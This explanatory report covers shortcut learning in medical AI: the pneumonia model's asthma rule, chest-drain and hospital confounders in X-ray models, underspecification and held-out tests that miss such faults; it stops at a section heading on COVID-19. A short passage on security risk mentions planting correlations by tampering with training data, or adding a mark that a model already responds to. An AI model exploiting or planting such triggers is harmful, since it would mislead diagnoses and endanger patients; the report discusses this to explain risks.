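# Medical AI that relies on the wrong features: how it fails in use, and why the failures are found late

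## What does it mean for a medical model to rely on the wrong feature?

Medical AI models use a patient's data to estimate how likely the patient is to have a disease, get worse or die. Some use images such as X-rays, some use health records, and some are language models that answer medical questions in text. Developers build nearly all of them by machine learning, in which a program searches thousands of past cases for patterns associated with the outcome. The program can use any pattern it finds, including ones a doctor would not accept as medical evidence. A model can therefore do well on past cases by using a pattern that has little to do with the disease, and fail on patients for whom that pattern does not hold.

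### The pneumonia model

The best-known example comes from a large research project in the mid-1990s, which tested whether machine learning could sort pneumonia patients by their risk of dying, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that the most accurate models were neural networks, which combine their inputs through layers of learned weights that people cannot easily interpret. On one dataset, a neural network scored 0.86 on a measure of how well a model ranks patients by risk, where 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. Logistic regression, an older and simpler statistical method, scored 0.77.

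The team was also trying a less accurate method that produces readable if-then rules. One of its rules was that a history of asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia. Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, recalls that the team took the rule to the doctors on the project, who consider asthma a serious risk factor. After thinking about it, they said the pattern was probably real. People with asthma watch their breathing and seek help early, and hospitals often sent them straight to intensive care. This care lowered their death rate below that of pneumonia patients in general.

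The pattern in the records was real, but it was dangerous to use for deciding whom to admit. A model that learned it would have rated asthma patients as low-risk, and a hospital that followed the model might have sent them home without the treatment that had produced their good results.

The researchers assumed that the networks had also learned the pattern the rule learner found. They knew several ways to repair the asthma error, but they dropped the networks because nobody could tell what else they had learned. Perhaps pregnant women had also received more intensive care, and the networks had learned to treat pregnancy as protective. The researchers chose logistic regression instead. It had learned the same thing about asthma, but as a single weight that anyone could see and change.

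The caution looks justified in hindsight. In 2015 Caruana and colleagues trained a new, readable model on one of the old datasets, with 14,199 patients, of whom 1,542 had died. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk, as did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, two patterns the original project had missed. The likely reason is again earlier and more aggressive care, though the researchers only suspect this. The networks harmed no patients, and nobody knows how many they would have harmed if they had been used.

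### Training, features and labels

A model is trained on past cases, each with a recorded answer called the *label*. In the pneumonia data, the label was whether the patient died. A *feature* is any property of the input that a model can use for its prediction. In health records, the features are mostly recorded values, and the pneumonia data had 46 per patient, from age and temperature to findings on a chest X-ray. In an image or a text, nobody lists the features in advance, and any pattern of pixels or words can serve as one. The training program measures the model's errors only by comparing its predictions with the labels, and it repeatedly adjusts the model to reduce those errors.

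Developers usually hold back a random part of the cases as a test set. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) use a toy example to show why this check can miss reliance on the wrong feature. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement but fell to random guessing when the shapes were elsewhere, because it had learned their position instead of their shape. A test set drawn from the same pool as the training pictures has the same arrangement, so a network can score just as well on it by using position as by using shape.

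In that example, position has a *spurious correlation* with the label, meaning a link that holds in the training data but not reliably where people use the model. *Shortcut learning* means learning to predict from such a link instead of from the intended evidence. A *distribution shift* exposes this. It is a difference between the training data and the data the model receives in use, caused for example by a new hospital, another scanner or a different mix of patients. The pneumonia model would have caused its own shift, because once hospitals acted on its scores, asthma patients would no longer have received the care that made them look low-risk.

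The obvious remedy is *external validation*, testing a model on patients from places or times not used to build it. It is still uncommon. In *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis*, Phuntsho, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) reviewed 705 studies that adapted large, general-purpose pretrained models to medical images. They could confirm independent external validation in 173 (24.5%).

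Researchers do not agree on what makes a correlation spurious. In statistics, the word means that the correlation is not causal. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) instead calls a correlation spurious if the feature is irrelevant to solving the task in the intended way. By that definition, a correlation can be spurious even if it is real and common in the world, as when a model recognises waterbirds by the water behind them. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2026) analysed 65 papers and found that very few relied on a causal definition. In those 65 papers, researchers objected to a correlation because it was irrelevant to the task, it failed on new data, a human would not have used it, or it did harm.

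These objections do not always apply together, as the asthma rule shows. Caruana notes that an insurer who wants to forecast which patients will survive should keep the rule, since it makes the forecast more accurate. The rule is wrong only for deciding whom to admit. A feature is therefore *undesired* for a particular decision if the model uses it although its designers or users would not accept it as a reason for that decision. Doctors can reasonably consider asthma, but none would accept it as a sign of safety. The model treated it as one only because asthma stood in for prompt, intensive treatment, which was not among the 46 features.

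### Measuring performance

Suppose a model screens 1,000 patients, of whom 100 have the disease.

| | Ill | Healthy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 80 | 90 | 170 |
| No alarm | 20 | 810 | 830 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

*Sensitivity* is the share of ill patients the model flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. *Specificity* is the share of healthy patients it leaves unflagged, here 810 of 900, or 90%. *Positive predictive value* (PPV) is the share of alarms that are correct, here 80 of 170, or 47%. PPV depends heavily on how common the disease is. If only 20 of the 1,000 patients were ill, the same sensitivity and specificity would give 16 correct alarms and 98 false ones, and the PPV would drop to 14%.

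All these figures change with the threshold, the score at which the model raises an alarm. The *AUROC*, which does not depend on the threshold, is the probability that the model scores a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it. The pneumonia network reached an AUROC of 0.86.

A good AUROC can hide differences in error rates between groups of patients. Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026), in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, tested 117 chest X-ray models in each of two hospitals and found no significant difference in AUROC between race groups in any of them. When all patients shared one threshold, however, false-alarm rates differed significantly between the groups in 107 of the models at one hospital, with a median gap of 12 false alarms per 100 X-rays without the finding. At the other hospital they differed in 54, with a median gap of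 6. A shortcut can also raise a model's test score. Asthma patients in the pneumonia test set really had died less often, so rating them as low-risk improved the model's score.

### Four kinds of undesired feature

Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues (2026), in *SHORTKIT-ML*, list many of the shortcuts that researchers have documented in medical models. Most known cases fit one of four kinds:

- objects and marks in the image, such as a ruler, or the letter that shows which side of the body is which;
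- traces of the hospital or scanner, as when the identity of the scanner predicted hip fracture labels perfectly;
- traces of what clinicians already did or suspected, such as the order for antibiotics that fed into a widely used sepsis alarm;
- patient characteristics such as race, sex or age, as when a model rates an X-ray as abnormal partly because the patient is old.

The types of wrong feature overlap. A chest drain is an object in the image, but it is there because someone has already treated a collapsed lung. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) notes that a model can therefore detect the treatment instead of the disease. This is also an example of *label leakage*, which means using information that exists only because someone already suspects or knows the answer.

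Even a missing value can reflect a clinician's judgement. The readable pneumonia model assigned a lower risk to patients with no recorded result for blood urea nitrogen, a blood test that can indicate kidney damage. Caruana and colleagues attribute this to doctors tending not to order the test for patients who seem healthy.

Patient characteristics are the hardest kind of feature to judge, because some of them are related to disease. Breast cancer is more common in women and melanoma in people with lighter skin, and a model that ignores these links may do worse. Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) make this point in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, and add that a model that relies on such links too heavily is likely to fail atypical patients, such as men with breast cancer or dark-skinned people with melanoma.

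### Encoding is not reliance

Neural networks can tell a patient's recorded race from an X-ray, which radiologists are not trained to do and perhaps cannot do. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, found that body mass does not explain this ability. A model given only the patient's body-mass index scored an AUROC of 0.55, while the X-ray models scored between 0.92 and 0.99 within groups of similar body mass. Current systems pick up such information without being told to. For example, RAD-DINO is a network that converts chest X-rays into lists of numbers for other models to use. According to *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (2026), sex can be predicted from those numbers with an AUROC of 1.00, age with 0.90 and race with 0.78.

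A diagnostic model can encode race without relying on it. A model *encodes* a feature if the feature can be recovered from its internal state, and it *relies on* the feature only if changing the feature changes the prediction. Researchers usually check whether a disease model encodes race by freezing the trained model, replacing its last layer and training the new layer to predict race.

Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, showed that being able to predict race from a model's features doesn't show whether the model uses race to diagnose disease. Features from their disease model predicted the three race groups in the data with AUROCs of 0.78 to 0.80. Features from a network trained only on everyday photographs gave 0.77 to 0.79, and those from a network with random weights gave 0.67 to 0.75.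 Neither of those two networks had learned to diagnose anything, so neither could have learned to use race in a diagnosis. The X-ray contains information about race, which can remain in a network's features whether or not the last layer gives it any weight.

Brown and colleagues trained models to detect fluid around the lungs on two versions of one dataset. In the skewed version, patients with fluid were on average 11 years older than patients without it. In the balanced version, the researchers had removed this age difference. Among models that encoded age about equally well, with an average error of roughly nine years, performance differed by 1.6% per decade of patient age in those trained on the balanced data and by 47% in those trained on the skewed data.

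A direct way to test whether a model relies on a feature is to change that feature and see whether the prediction changes. *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026) does this with artificial images that alter the view, the direction in which the X-rays passed through the body. The diagnostic model had trained on data in which the view was closely associated with fluid around the lungs, and its predictions changed at a rate of 0.593. The method needs strong assumptions about what else would change along with the view, and real data probably violate them, according to the paper.

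A negative check for encoding does not rule out reliance either. Glocker and colleagues treat a positive result as necessary for reliance, though not sufficient. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025), a study of image networks that count objects, casts doubt on whether it is necessary. In the middle layers, some internal states influenced the answer even though a simple readout could barely recover the count from them. In the final layer, the states for the same parts of the image had no influence, although the count was easy to read from them. Counting objects is very different from radiology, but the result suggests that a negative check means little unless researchers have looked in the right layer.

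### A wrong feature is not a wrong label

A model can also use only acceptable features and predict the wrong thing. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial program that health systems used to choose patients for extra help. The program predicted the cost of a patient's care, not how ill the patient was. Black patients had less access to care, so their care cost less, and at any given score they were considerably sicker than White patients. Correcting the disparity would have raised the share of extra-help patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%.

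Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2021), in *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B*, argue that this mechanism is distinct from other sources of bias and harder to detect. One reason it is harder to detect is that external validation can miss it. Validation at another hospital can expose a shortcut, because the feature may not predict the outcome there. But a model that predicts costs will pass validation if that hospital also records costs and spends less on Black patients.

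The United Kingdom's system for allocating donor livers has had both faults. Since 2018 it has offered livers to patients according to how much longer each would live with a transplant than without one. Narayanan, Wang and colleagues describe a fault in the label in *Does the UK’s liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, explaining that the calculation counts only the first five years. Younger patients are more likely to survive five years without a transplant, so their predicted gain is small, even if they stand to gain decades. The system also had a fault in its use of a feature, much like the asthma rule. It predicted that a patient with cancer would survive longer on the waiting list than an otherwise identical patient without it, and for about three years it rarely allocated livers to cancer patients. A 2022 revision dealt with the cancer problem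 but left the five-year limit in place. The health service rejects the claim that young adults cannot get a liver through the system, and counts 133 patients aged 17 to 39 who did so over three years.

The asthma case is borderline. Its label recorded whether patients died after whatever treatment the hospital gave them, but the project needed their risk before anyone had chosen a treatment. If the label had measured that risk, asthma would have counted as a danger. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) studies this kind of conflict, using arrests as a stand-in for crime. It concludes that developers should leave out a feature if, given the other features, it correlates with the recorded label in one direction and with the true outcome in the other. Asthma appears to meet that condition, but Caruana would rather keep the variable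 and edit what the model has learned from it. A better label would settle the matter, but hospitals cannot ethically withhold treatment from asthma patients to record one.

### Safety risk and security risk

These cases are all *safety risks*, in which a model relies on something it should not and patients suffer although everyone involved acted in good faith. The same weakness is a *security risk* if someone can exploit it on purpose. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* separates correlations that enter a dataset by accident from those that someone plants there, for example by tampering with the training data. An attacker may not need access to the training data. If a model already responds to a mark in the corner of an image, they only have to know about the mark and add it.

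## Why does training favour the wrong feature?

Training rewards any feature that helps a model match the labels, whether or not a doctor would accept it. Sometimes the wrong feature is the best predictor in the training data, and then even a perfect learning method would use it. Neural networks also tend to learn features that are easy to detect, even when harder ones predict better.

### A worked example: the chest drain

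In a collapsed lung, or pneumothorax, air is trapped between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors commonly treat it with a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out and is easy to see on an X-ray. Suppose a developer trains a model to detect collapsed lungs using 2,000 X-rays, half of them from patients with the condition. The true sign of a collapsed lung is visible in 80% of these patients and seems to be visible in 20% of the others. A drain is present in 90% of the patients with a collapsed lung, who have already been treated, and in 5% of the others, who have it for another reason. Within each group, the sign is equally common in patients with and without a drain.

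| X-ray shows | Ill | Healthy | Share who are ill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drain and sign | 720 | 10 | 98.6% |
| Drain, no sign | 180 | 40 | 81.8% |
| Sign, no drain | 80 | 190 | 29.6% |
| Neither | 20 | 760 | 2.6% |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50% |

The best way to combine two such findings is to give each a weight and add the weights up. The weight is the natural logarithm of how many times more common the finding is among the ill than among the healthy:

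- sign present: ln(0.80/0.20) = +1.39
- sign absent: ln(0.20/0.80) = −1.39
- drain present: ln(0.90/0.05) = +2.89
- drain absent: ln(0.10/0.95) = −2.25

Half the patients are ill, so the sum starts at zero, and a total above zero means that illness is more likely than not. A drain without the sign gives 2.89 − 1.39 = +1.50, so the answer is "ill". The sign without a drain gives 1.39 − 2.25 = −0.86, so the answer is "healthy". The sign never changes the answer, so the best classifier's answer depends only on whether there is a drain. This classifier correctly labels 900 of the ill patients and 950 of the healthy ones, an accuracy of 92.5%, and its AUROC is about 0.97. A model that used only the true sign would have an accuracy of 80% and an AUROC of 0.80.

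Untreated patients most need a diagnosis. The better-scoring model catches none of the 100 ill patients without a drain, while a model using only the true sign would catch 80 of them.

The model's scores still contain the information needed to find the ill patients among the untreated. It gives untreated patients with the sign a 30% chance of being ill and those without it a 3% chance. If we draw one ill and one healthy patient at random from the untreated, the ill one has the higher score 64% of the time and the two tie 32% of the time. Counting ties as half, the AUROC among the untreated is 0.80, the same as the sign achieves alone. The model misses every untreated ill patient because it raises an alarm only at 50%. Lowering the threshold to 25% would catch 80 of the 100, but it would also add 190 false alarms and reduce overall accuracy to 87%. A developer who chose the threshold for accuracy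 would therefore keep it at 50%.

The 30% is correct for the training data, where 80 of the 270 patients with the sign and no drain were ill. It becomes wrong when the mix of patients changes. In an emergency department where nobody has a drain yet and half the patients are ill, 80% of those with the sign have a collapsed lung, but the model's estimate is still 30%.

### The same gap in a real network

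*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) reports this pattern in a network trained on a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. A radiologist reviewing the network's errors noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it missed had no drain. The dataset did not record drains, so the radiologist labelled them in the test images by hand. A drain was present in 80% of the test set's collapsed lungs.

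The network's AUROC for collapsed lung was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without. Its PPV, the share of its alarms that were correct, was 0.90 with drains and 0.60 without. The difference in PPV is hard to interpret, because a collapsed lung is presumably much more common among patients with a drain, and that alone raises PPV.

The AUROC gap suggests that the real network also ranked untreated patients poorly, which a lower threshold could not fix. How much of this gap the worked example can explain depends on which patients without a collapsed lung the researchers compared each group with, and the paper does not report this. If they compared patients with drains only to others with drains, and patients without drains only to others without, the worked example would give 0.80 for both groups, and the measured gap would need another cause. Perhaps the untreated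 collapses were smaller and harder to see, or the network had learned the true sign badly because the drain made it unnecessary. If they compared both groups with the same patients without a collapsed lung, the worked example gives 0.99 for treated patients and 0.76 for untreated ones, and no other cause is needed.

The researchers also did not erase the drains and run the network again, so the gap is weaker evidence of reliance than a changed prediction would be. They call the general problem *hidden stratification*, in which a label such as "collapsed lung" covers several distinct groups of patients and a good average hides poor performance in one of them. A shortcut is only one possible cause. A hip-fracture network in the same paper caught 98.1% of all fractures but only 90.0% of the subtle ones, which are harder to see. For the drains, a shortcut is the most natural explanation. Whatever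 the cause, the network did worst on the patients in most danger, since an untreated collapsed lung can kill and a treated one is usually harmless.

### Networks take up easy features first

In the worked example, training favours the drain because it predicts better. Networks can also prefer a feature that predicts worse. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, joined small pictures in pairs, with a handwritten 0 always above a car and a handwritten 1 always above a truck. The digit alone is enough to give the right answer every time, and a network trained only on the photographs was right 95.4% of the time. Yet all four network designs trained on the pairs relied on the digit alone. Swapping the photographs at random did not change their answers, but swapping the digits reduced them to guessing.

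The team also built artificial data in which one simple feature was right 95% of the time and several complex features were always right. A single straight boundary is enough to separate the two classes using the simple feature, while the complex features need a boundary made of several straight pieces. The networks used the simple feature and scored about 95%. When the researchers removed it, the same networks learned the complex features and scored 100%.

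These datasets exaggerate the contrast, and the team only conjectures that ordinary data behave the same way. Networks also do not always ignore the harder feature completely. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) examined the most important components inside networks trained on the digit-and-photograph task and found that the networks do pick up the photograph. In this report's terms, they encode it without relying on it. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026), however, proves for a small mathematical model of training that a simple spurious feature competes with the true one and eventually suppresses it. How much of the true evidence survives inside a network probably varies from case to case.

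"Simple" is also a vague description of what makes a model favour a feature. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) separate *predictivity*, how reliably a feature indicates the label, from *availability*, how easily a model can extract the feature from the input. They made artificial data in which a core feature was right 90% of the time and a shortcut was right less often, then made the shortcut more available by enlarging its signal. When the signal was large enough, networks relied more on the shortcut than on the core feature. This bias was stronger in deeper networks and nearly absent in linear models, which only add up weighted inputs.

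They also derived a rule for a simplified network with one hidden layer. The feature with the larger product *a* × *μ* has more influence, where *a* is the size of the feature's signal and *μ* measures how far apart the feature's average values are in the two classes. A feature that is right 90% of the time has a *μ* of 1.28, and one that is right 85% of the time has a *μ* of 1.04. By this rule, the less accurate feature has more influence once its signal is more than about 1.24 times as large as the other's.

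Size is one thing that makes a feature in an image more available to a network. Hermann and colleagues drew a circle and a square whose colours both indicated the class, and a standard image network favoured the larger shape even when it was less reliable. Networks they trained to tell waterbirds from landbirds relied on the background more than its predictive value justified. These networks did better on birds in unusual surroundings when the researchers shrank the background or removed its colour. A chest drain or a hospital's typical image brightness may have the same advantage over a faint line at the edge of a lung, though these experiments did not include medical images.

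A linear model can still learn to rely on the wrong feature if that feature predicts the label. Logistic regression, which is linear, also learned the asthma pattern.

Researchers have several explanations for the preference, none of them complete, and one concerns the order in which networks learn. *Position* (2026), a paper on how networks change during training, describes evidence that they first learn how the classes differ on average, then how pairs of features vary together, and only later more intricate patterns. Early learning can also limit what is learned later. Geirhos and colleagues note that, with the usual measure of error, a network tends to stop learning once it has found a simple predictor. In the drain example, the drain explains 1,850 of the 2,000 labels, which leaves few errors to learn from. A large network can eliminate even those by memorising the individual X-rays,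 as *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* points out.

The gradual adjustment of weights cannot fully explain the preference for simple solutions, however. According to *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026), other ways of searching for a good network favour them too, possibly because far more settings of the weights produce a simple solution than a complex one. *Position* adds that training may actually favour frequent patterns, which in natural data also happen to be simple.

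The design of the network also affects which feature it learns. The small network that told stars from moons by their position had a separate weight for every pixel. Geirhos and colleagues point out that a convolutional network, which applies the same filters across the whole image, could not have used that shortcut.

### More data helps only if the true feature predicts better

It seems natural to expect that enough data would correct the problem. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, worked out when it should. They treat training as a search for the shortest description of the labels. The description has two parts: the rule itself, which takes *L* bits, and the corrections for what the rule gets wrong, which take *E* bits per case. For *N* cases the total is

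*L* + *N* × *E*.

With few cases, the simple rule wins because *L* dominates. A complex but more accurate rule takes over once

*N* > (*L*<sub>true</sub> − *L*<sub>shortcut</sub>) / (*E*<sub>shortcut</sub> − *E*<sub>true</sub>).

If the true rule takes 2,000 more bits to describe but saves half a bit per case, a network should switch to it at 4,000 cases. The team tested the theory on handwritten digits whose colour tended to match the label. Across their experiments, networks switched features at close to the predicted dataset sizes, with a correlation of 0.976.

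Under the formula, more data helps only if the true rule makes fewer errors than the shortcut. In the drain example the true sign makes more errors, so another million X-rays from the same hospitals would not make the model rely on the drain any less.

More data can even lead a network to rely on the wrong feature. In another version of the experiment, each image carried a small watermark that predicted the label better than the digit's shape did, but only for images from the same sources as the training data. The watermarks came in many patterns, so a network needed many examples to learn them. Networks trained on a moderate amount of data relied on the shape, but those trained on more relied on the watermarks and would have failed on images from a new source. The team acknowledges that real features rarely separate as cleanly as colour, shape and watermark. Still, the result is a reason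 to doubt that a very large collection of scans is safe merely because it is large.

### Equally good models can rely on different features

In many tasks, the data do not determine which feature a model should use, so the one it uses depends on chance. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training process *underspecified* if it can produce many different models that score about equally well on held-out cases. This becomes a problem when those models behave differently on other data.

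The paper illustrates the idea with an epidemic. Early on, infections grow at the transmission rate minus the recovery rate, and the early case counts reveal only that difference. Suppose that growth rate is 0.2 per day. A transmission rate of 0.3 with a ten-day illness fits (0.3 − 0.1), and so does a rate of 0.7 with a two-day illness (0.7 − 0.5). In the standard model of an epidemic, about 30% of the population would be infected at the peak of the first epidemic and under 5% at the peak of the second. A forecaster could not tell which to expect from the early counts, however carefully the model was fitted to them.

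D'Amour and colleagues then looked for the same effect in medical models. They trained several copies of each model, changing little except the random starting weights, and compared the copies in *stress tests*, which examine behaviour the ordinary test leaves out.

Ten copies of a model trained to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina had similar AUROCs on 3,712 ordinary test images. Their AUROCs varied more on 287 images from a type of camera absent from the training data, and this wider spread was unlikely to result from the smaller sample alone (p = 0.007). Two of the copies gave about equally accurate risk estimates on images from the four types of camera in the training data, but their accuracy differed clearly on images from the new type.

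Ten copies of a model that classifies skin conditions had similar overall accuracy, but their accuracy varied more within some skin types. The evidence for this is weak, because the variation exceeded what chance would readily produce in only one of the four skin types the researchers checked, a darker type with 798 images (p = 0.03). They call the result exploratory.

**Kidney injury.** The health-record experiment is the most informative because the researchers changed the suspect feature directly. They trained 15 models on the records of 703,782 patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs, using five random starts for each of three network types. Every six hours, each model estimated a patient's risk of acute kidney injury within the next 48 hours. On the ordinary test, the 15 models scored between 34.59 and 36.61 on a scale that combines sensitivity and PPV.

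Doctors usually check kidney function in a routine morning blood test and order extra tests at other hours for patients who need closer watching, so the time of a test partly reflects how concerned the doctor was. The researchers shifted the times in each record, then also removed blood tests not directly relevant to diagnosing kidney injury. The models' scores fell and varied more from one model to another. Two models that differed only in their random starting values differed widely in how much their decisions changed, and the changes were mostly for different patients or at different times. In a preliminary check, a model trained without the time of day did just as well on the unaltered records, so the models had not needed that feature to score well.

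The drain is different because using it raises the test score, so every well-trained copy would make the same mistake. D'Amour and colleagues call this a *structural* failure. Catching the untreated patients would lower the drain model's accuracy by at least 5.5 points. An underspecified model can, in principle, improve without lowering its test score, because some copies with equal scores do better than others on the new camera or the shifted records. But to find them, the developer has to think of the right stress test.

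### Why held-out tests miss the fault

Suppose the developer of the drain model sets aside a random 500 of the 2,000 X-rays for testing. About 90% of the ill patients among them will have drains, just as in the training data, so the model will again score about 92.5%. A larger test set would only make that figure more precise. If the developer also trained a model on the true sign alone and used the test to choose between the two, the drain model would score more than 12 points higher and be chosen. Its overall sensitivity would be a reassuring 90%, even though it would detect the illness in every treated patient and miss it in every untreated one.

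*Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) concludes that minimising errors on the training data cannot guarantee good behaviour on different data, and that developers must add information about the task. For example, the images and labels do not contain the fact that a drain is a treatment, so someone has to supply it.

Assigning images to the training and test data at random can make matters worse, because a patient with several images can end up in both. *More slices, less truth*, a study of heart scans, notes that papers that split their data this way usually report accuracies above 95%, while those that keep patients apart report 60% to 90%. Keeping patients apart fixes that error but doesn't solve the drain problem, because the test patients have drains too.

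External validation can reveal the fault, but only if the correlation is different at the new hospital. The drain model's sensitivity there is simply the share of ill patients who already have a drain. If half the patients are ill and 5% of the healthy ones have drains, as before, the results are:

| Ill patients with a drain at the new hospital | Sensitivity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 92.5% |
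| 50% | 50% | 72.5% |
| 10% | 10% | 52.5% |

If a second hospital also takes most of its X-rays after treatment, a model that relies on chest drains would score about as well there, which would reinforce the developer's confidence. This overlap is quite likely, since hospitals everywhere treat collapsed lungs with drains. External validation is better at exposing features specific to one hospital. Geirhos and colleagues cite a pneumonia model that could recognise particular hospitals, for example from a metal token on the X-ray, and did surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals.

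Testing treated and untreated patients separately would expose the drain model's failure at any of these hospitals, without new X-rays. But the developer must first suspect the drain, and then find out which patients had one. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that the groups in which medical models fail often do not match the information developers have on record. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) reports that some failures also follow properties of the image signal that no clinical record contains, so developers cannot use the records to group patients by those properties.

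## What have audits found models using in place of disease?

Audits have found research models relying on the hospital that took an image, the position of the patient, and other conditions that tend to accompany the disease the model is meant to detect. Most audits from 2018 to 2023 concerned X-rays and the traces hospitals leave in them. Since 2025, researchers have also examined the general-purpose image networks on which developers now build many medical models, and models that read tissue slides, where the wrong feature is often a real biological one.

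### Pneumonia and the hospital

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained networks on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), or both. They tested each network on held-out X-rays from both places and on X-rays from Indiana. Signs of pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai, compared with 1.2% from the NIH and 1.0% from Indiana. The table gives the AUROCs.

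| Trained on | Mount Sinai | NIH | Both pooled | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| NIH | 0.695 | 0.750 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Both | 0.805 | 0.733 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on both hospitals had an AUROC of 0.931 on their pooled X-rays, much higher than on either hospital's X-rays alone. In about three quarters of the pairs that the AUROC compares in the pooled test set, the ill patient comes from Mount Sinai and the healthy one from the NIH, so a model can rank those pairs correctly just by telling the hospitals apart. When the researchers ranked patients by hospital alone, ignoring the X-rays, they got an AUROC of 0.861.

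A network trained to identify which of the two hospitals an X-ray came from was right for more than 99.9% of the X-rays from each. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image. Covering it would probably not have made the hospital much harder to identify, because in a sample of NIH X-rays, nearly three quarters of the regions in an average image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

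This doesn't prove that the pneumonia network relied on which hospital an image came from, because the hospitals differed in other ways. Mount Sinai's patients were older, many were too unstable to travel to the radiology department, and its cases were labeled positive more readily. The team therefore built five training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with pneumonia in 5% of patients overall. The sets differed only in how the pneumonia cases were split between the hospitals.

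| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUROC, both hospitals pooled | AUROC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The better a patient's hospital predicted the diagnosis, the higher the network scored on patients from its training sites, and the wider the gap between that score and its score in Indiana. Ordinary overfitting, in which a network memorises its training cases, cannot explain this, because every score comes from patients the network had not seen.

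It is less certain that the networks became worse in Indiana, because Indiana had only 39 X-rays with pneumonia and the margins of error in the last column overlap. With the natural data, the network trained on both hospitals had the highest score there. But that score was 0.82, when its developers would have told users to expect 0.93.

The problem also occurs within a single hospital. Another network could distinguish images from Mount Sinai's emergency department and its inpatient wards without error, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The two used scanners from different makers, and the hospital's archive stored one department's images with inverted colours. The researchers noticed this only when they reviewed the images by hand.

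### Hip fractures and hospital routine

Some of the same researchers then tested a hip-fracture model for a much longer list of possible confounders. In *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019) collected 23,602 hip X-rays from Mount Sinai, together with five facts about each patient (age, sex, body-mass index, pain and any recent fall) and 14 about how the hospital had handled the case, such as the scanner used and whether the doctor had marked the order as a priority.

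One network detected fractures from X-rays with an AUROC of 0.78. Predictions based only on facts about how the case was handled, known when the X-ray was taken, had an AUROC of 0.89, and adding the image did not improve them.

To find out what the network was using, the team kept the 207 X-rays in the test set that showed a fracture and compared them with X-rays without a fracture from patients whose recorded details were similar. For example, if doctors mark most suspected fractures as a priority, the matched patients without fractures also have priority orders, so signs of urgency in the image no longer help the network tell the two groups apart.

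| Healthy patients matched on | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Nothing (random choice) | 0.77 |
| Age and sex | 0.76 |
| All five patient facts | 0.67 |
| Patient facts and handling | 0.52 |

The last figure is indistinguishable from guessing, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.46 to 0.58. The network had apparently learned almost nothing about what a broken hip looks like. An audit that balanced only age and sex would have found nothing wrong.

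The team also found that the scanner model can be predicted perfectly from the image, with an AUROC of 1.00. Cajas and colleagues wrongly cite the study as showing that scanner identity predicts fracture perfectly.

Hip-fracture models do not have to fail in this way. The team applied the same test to a network that Gale and colleagues built in Adelaide, and its AUROC stayed at 0.99. Its developers had about twice as many images as the Mount Sinai team, with a fracture rate of 12% instead of 3%. They also cropped each image to the hip joint and kept it at 1,024 pixels a side, while the Mount Sinai team shrank whole X-rays to 299 pixels a side. Mount Sinai's network learned from only 572 X-rays with a fracture, and some of the breaks may not have been visible at the reduced size. However, the Adelaide records contained fewer facts to match on, so the test of the Adelaide network was less strict.

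### COVID-19 and the limits of outside data

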